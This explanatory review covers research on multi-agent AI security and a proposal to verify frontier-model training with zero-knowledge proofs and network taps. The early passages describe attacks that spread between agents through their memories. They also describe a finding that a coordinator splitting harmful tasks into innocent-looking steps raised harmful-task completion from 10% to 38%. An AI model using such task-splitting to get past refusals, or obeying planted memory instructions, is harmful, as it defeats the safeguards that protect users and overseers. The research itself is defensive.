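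Measuring how much a defence reduces performance also requires testing the same model with and without it. *The Price of Safety* (2026), which tested defences for agents' memories on ordinary conversations, found that a change of model accounted for most of a performance loss that earlier work had attributed to a defence. Peigné and colleagues avoided this mistake by comparing each model with its own undefended version.

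They also kept the laboratory's organisation fixed, although organisation can greatly affect security. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) varied how agents divided the work, who could talk to whom and what each could remember. A single GPT-4o agent completed 10% of harmful browsing tasks. When a coordinator split the work between two specialists, who saw only small, innocent-looking steps, the figure rose to 38%, while performance on harmless tasks barely changed. On harmful coding tasks, two specialists were also riskier than one agent, but four were less risky than two. No arrangement was safest in every case, so a vaccine that works in a seven-agent laboratory could fail in a team with a different structure.

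Some newer defences rely less on each agent's judgement. Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, give the same subtask to several agents and select the answer closest in meaning to a large enough group of the others. Their method withstood every attack they tried and performed about as well as existing methods on ordinary work. But it needs several agents per role, most of them honest. Peigné's laboratory had one agent per role, so no other agent could outvote Faraday if it gave bad safety advice.

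Other work is closer to the active vaccines. *Cowpox* distributes "cure samples" that help agents recognise and resist an attack. In Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026), a small fraction of agents began behaving protectively without a vaccine, which limited how far attacks spread. This makes it more plausible that a few alert agents can protect a group, but it doesn't show that false memories are the best way to make agents alert.

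Recovery from attacks has received less attention. Yang and colleagues identify it as one of the main challenges for defences, since stopping an attack does not undo the changes it has already made. The active defences in Peigné's laboratory got agents to warn each other, but could not remove the malicious instruction from the memory of an agent that had already accepted it.

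## Checking how frontier models are trained: the 2026 proposal and Peigné's present role

Peigné's newest work is about how developers train models rather than how the models behave afterwards. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, he and his colleagues propose a method that would let an outside auditor check a training run without seeing the company's data or the model's design. They designed it for the most advanced ("frontier") models and for pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training a language model. They measured some of the parts, but nobody has built the whole system.

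### Peigné at the GPAI Policy Lab

Peigné is now affiliated with the General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Policy Lab, which a listing on the jobs site makesense places in Puteaux, just outside Paris. Tom David, a co-founder of the Lab and its chief executive, is also an appointed expert on the EU's scientific panel for AI. According to Oxford AIGI, the Lab promotes international cooperation on the security and control of general-purpose AI. Its staff study the risk that people lose control of advanced models, ways to verify claims about those models, and what could get states to coordinate.

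The only description of Peigné's job, "AI security researcher", is on 42AI's board page. No source gives a start date. The paper's references list European and American legal texts accessed on 22 April 2026, so the project was under way by then, but Peigné could have joined the Lab well before that.

Peigné's share of the work is also hard to establish. Peigné is the paper's first author and submitted it, but unlike the multi-agent paper, it does not state who did what. Co-author Paul Wang, a mathematician, later applied for funding to continue the research. In the application, Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), Wang names Peigné, Ky Nguyen and Dimitris Kolonelos as colleagues from the Lab's verification programme. Wang would mainly do theory, while an "implementation team" would run experiments and build prototypes. Wang does not say who is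 on that team or who leads the programme. A workshop summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), mentions the Lab among the groups working on proofs of how much computation a training run used, but does not name Peigné.

### Why check training at all?

Some laws single out powerful AI models by their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The EU AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A US executive order used 10^26 until its revocation in 2025. In both cases, the regulator depends on the developer to report the number. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the main worked example in the paper, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the European threshold.

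Peigné and colleagues think this problem would be worse for a treaty, because rival states have less reason to trust each other's companies. They compare AI with nuclear and chemical weapons, where inspections support the agreements, and with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has had no means of verification since it took effect in 1975. They conclude that a way to check training must exist before states start negotiating.

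Their own examples only partly support that conclusion. Nuclear inspectors gained environmental sampling through a 1997 protocol, decades after the treaty it serves, and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer got its non-compliance procedure five years after states signed the protocol. States can evidently agree first and improve the checks later. Still, negotiators can offer more if they already have a working method than if they have to promise to invent one.

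### How the design works

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the data behind it. For example, a developer could use one to prove that a model stayed under a compute limit without disclosing the model. Researchers have built such proofs for single answers from a language model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove because it runs for a long time, often involves randomness, and consists of steps that each depend on the last.

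Another difficulty is that most of these proof systems work with exact whole numbers, whereas the chips that train models (GPUs) round after each operation, so the order of additions matters. If a chip keeps only two significant digits, adding 4 to 100 gives 104, which rounds to 100, and adding another 4 gives 100 again. But adding the two 4s first and then adding 100 gives 108, which rounds to 110. Earlier systems avoided this problem by proving the computations of a whole-number approximation of the model. Peigné and colleagues want to prove what the chips actually computed, so their method checks the rounding too. The trainer therefore has to fix the order of operations so that rerunning a step gives exactly the same result.

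Before training, the trainer publishes a fingerprint of the training specification (which includes the model's architecture), the dataset and the starting weights, the numbers that training will adjust. A hash function makes the fingerprint by turning any amount of data into a short string that changes if the data does. For the dataset and the weights, the trainer hashes each piece, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left, the Merkle root. If H is the hash function, R a Merkle root and ‖ joins strings end to end, the trainer publishes:

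H( H(specification) ‖ R(dataset) ‖ R(starting weights) )

The trainer can later reveal one item and the neighbouring hashes along its path to the root, which lets anyone confirm that the item was there from the start. For a billion items, the path is about 30 hashes long.

At every training step, the trainer publishes Merkle roots, which are short fingerprints of data, for six sets of intermediate values in every layer of the model. Each entry in this record depends on the one before, so nobody can change an earlier entry without being detected. For Llama 3.1 405B, the trainer would fingerprint about 35 GB of data per step.

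A dishonest trainer could still invent a consistent set of fingerprints for a computation that never took place, so the auditor needs independent evidence from the network. Large training runs use many machines, called nodes, that constantly exchange results. The auditor attaches a passive tap to the cables between nodes and hashes the traffic. Programmable network cards could do the same job sooner and without new equipment, but the auditor would then have to trust the cards' software and supply chain.

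The auditor then challenges the trainer, using a secret random number it committed to before training. Once the trainer's record is frozen, the auditor reveals the number, which determines the steps, layers and values to check, so the trainer could not have known during training which parts would be checked. To answer, the trainer reloads the stored weights, runs the chosen step again and passes the results to a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that proves another program ran correctly. Here that program is a public checker, which tests whether the values match the earlier fingerprints and the network record, and whether a random selection of the arithmetic is right. The auditor gets a proof of about 200 KB and never sees the weights, the data or the specification, though the public record reveals the number of layers and the model's rough size.

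The design has three types of proof:

- The *genesis proof* ties the published commitments to real hardware. The auditor picks random items from the dataset, and the trainer proves that one full training step on them, from the starting weights, followed the specification.
- *In-training step proofs* answer the random challenges about the rest of the run.
- *Ex-ante attestations* turn promises made before training into running checks. If the trainer promised a maximum number of operations, each step proof adds that step's operations to a running total and fails if the total exceeds the maximum.

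### What random checks can catch

Suppose that 1% of the steps in a run are false and that any challenge to a false step exposes it. An auditor who makes 300 independent random challenges then has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of finding no false steps. With 1,000 challenges, that chance falls to about 0.004%.

Rare cheating is much harder to catch. If only one step in a run of 100,000 is false, 1,000 challenges have about a 1% chance of finding it. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge this and call their method "detection-grade". The method is probably good enough for enforcing a compute limit, since one extra step adds very little compute, but it protects less well against someone who plants a hidden behaviour in a few carefully chosen steps.

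Cheating on compute limits also leaves obvious traces. A model with wider layers than declared has weights that don't fit the published Merkle tree. Extra steps show up as extra network traffic. If a trainer secretly uses twice the declared data, about half the steps will contain items missing from the committed dataset, and seven random checks will expose this with 99% probability. But these checks only cover the machines the auditor is watching. A second training run in an undeclared data centre would leave no trace in the record, so a treaty would also need a way to find large clusters of chips.

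### What it would cost

The main estimate is that verification would add about 2–10% to the cost of training Llama 3.1 405B, assuming a $100 million budget. This estimate is only partly based on measurements.

| Item | Estimated cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the arithmetic repeatable | 1.6–8.2% of training | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight GPUs, then applied to the larger model |
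| Fingerprinting intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate that assumes better software than the authors' current version |
| Storing weights from 100 steps | 81 TB, under 0.1% | Calculated from the model's size |
| Mixed programme of challenges | $326,000, about 0.33% | Estimate |
| 1,000 challenges that each cover a full step | $14 million, about 14% | Estimate |

The first three rows make up the 2–10%. The overhead of repeatable arithmetic rose with the length of text the model processed at once, from 1.6% at 2,048 tokens to 8.2% at 8,192, so it could be higher for models trained on longer texts. The measurements also left out a common way of splitting single calculations across GPUs. For that method, the only repeatable settings the authors found reduced the bandwidth between GPUs by 64–89%. They expect custom software to fix this and think the effect on total training time may be small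 anyway, but they haven't tested either.

The last two rows show the cost of the proofs, which depends heavily on the choice of audit. The $326,000 programme consists mostly of 10,000 cheap challenges that each check a single operation, and only ten of its challenges cover a full step. If 1% of steps were false, those ten would catch a false one less than 10% of the time. The cheap challenges would catch widespread cheating but could easily miss a change confined to one part of a step. The 300 full-step challenges in the example above would cost about $4.2 million, and 1,000 would take the total well above $10 million. By the proposal's estimate, an auditor who only wants to enforce a compute limit could do so for $15,000–25,000.

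The audit could also need more storage than the table suggests. The 81 TB figure covers the weights from 100 steps, but the auditor may ask about any step in the run. Keeping the weights from all 100,000 steps would take about 81,000 TB. Alternatively, the trainer could save occasional checkpoints and recompute the steps between them, or the auditor could finish checking each stretch of the run before the trainer deletes it. The paper outlines this last option but does not fully analyze its security.

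### Against earlier estimates and later work

Baker, Kulp and colleagues had been much more pessimistic in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a report on how states could check each other's compliance. As Peigné and colleagues summarise it, the report put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs for training at about 500,000-fold and warned that the proofs would expose the model's architecture. Peigné and colleagues reply that these are problems with the existing methods, not with zero-knowledge proofs in general.

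The two numbers are hard to compare because the 2–10% is mostly the overhead of keeping records that would allow a proof later. Proving remains very slow in the new design. The proposal estimates that a proof of one full step would occupy a cluster of 16,384 GPUs for about 25 minutes, and assumes that the step itself takes about a second. The 25 minutes already includes a large saving from checking only a sample of the arithmetic within the step. Most of the improvement comes from proving much less, which gives the auditor a weaker guarantee than a proof of the whole run. That seems a sensible trade for a compute limit.

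Research from later in 2026 confirms that proving everything is still impractical. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) timed an existing system that proves one step of a light form of fine-tuning (further training after pre-training). For a 7-billion-parameter model, the proof took 5,000 to 11,100 times as long as the step. They also list "commit first, prove later", the basic idea of Peigné's design, as an open problem. They cite a fine-tuning system that records intermediate values and later rechecks samples in trusted hardware. Its overhead was 11–36%, compared with the 0.5–1.5% that Peigné and colleagues expect for fingerprinting. The two systems differ in many ways, but the gap is a good reason to measure fingerprinting's overhead at scale.

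Another approach is to prove something about the finished model instead of the training run. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to a model, the auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves how well the model did. Proving the main calculations for a 13-billion-parameter model took 131 seconds, and this time doesn't depend on how long the training lasted. The method would suit claims about what a model can do, but it can't enforce a compute threshold, since two models with the same score may have needed very different amounts of computation.

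The closest alternative is *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), which aims to let researchers trust each other's published results. Its system also fingerprints the model at every step and replays random steps. In real training runs of models with up to 2 billion parameters, it made training at most 1.19 times slower and used at most 1.11 times the memory. The fast version runs a disguised program on the trainer's own computer and assumes that the trainer cannot tamper with it. That may be acceptable for a research leaderboard, but a government checking a rival would want something stronger, such as Peigné's network tap.

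None of these papers tests Peigné's design directly, but the 19% in Liu and Sharma's largest test suggests that 2–10% may be optimistic. However, their system does different work, and a frontier developer could put far more effort into optimising it.

### What is still missing

The design covers only "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every word. Many leading models are mixtures of experts, which process each word with a few specialised parts selected as the model runs, so the trainer can't declare the full sequence of operations in advance. The design also leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored attempts, and training spread over several data centres. Peigné and colleagues expect to add all of these without starting again, but they acknowledge that mixtures of experts and reinforcement learning matter more and more for the most capable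 models. By the time the system is ready, it may cover less of the training that goes into those models.

The network tap also has a gap, since it monitors traffic between nodes but not between the GPUs inside each node, where much of the communication takes place. Closing this gap would probably require security features that current GPUs lack.

The paper lists thirteen open problems, three of which its authors consider critical. One is to make the most troublesome calculation, the backward pass of the attention mechanism, repeatable with less than 5% overhead, when current versions add 23–82%. Another is to match the raw bytes on the network to the values they represent, which is difficult because standard communication software arranges them differently depending on its settings. The riskiest is to prove backpropagation, the calculation that works out how to adjust each weight, in the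 chips' own arithmetic. The target is a model with only a million parameters, which nobody has achieved. The authors say they would have to redesign the protocol if this turns out to be impossible.

Ordinary hardware faults also complicate these checks. GPUs occasionally corrupt a value without reporting an error, and the 2026 proposal estimates that this would happen between 100 and 1,000 times in a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Such a fault could make an honest trainer fail a check, and a dishonest trainer could try to pass off deliberate changes as faults.

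With this much unresolved, "is possible" in the title is a stronger claim than the paper can support. Xia and colleagues cite the same preprint under a more cautious title, *Proposals and challenges for zero-knowledge verification of frontier AI training*, so its authors may have come to agree.

Peigné and colleagues estimated that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, or until around mid-2029, if work on the open problems is coordinated. They estimated that purpose-built verification chips would take six to ten years. In the grant application that Manifund approved, Wang warns that the research could fail if secure protocols cost too much and affordable ones are open to attack. In that case, Wang hopes to map the trade-off between cost and security, and perhaps to prove that some combinations are impossible.
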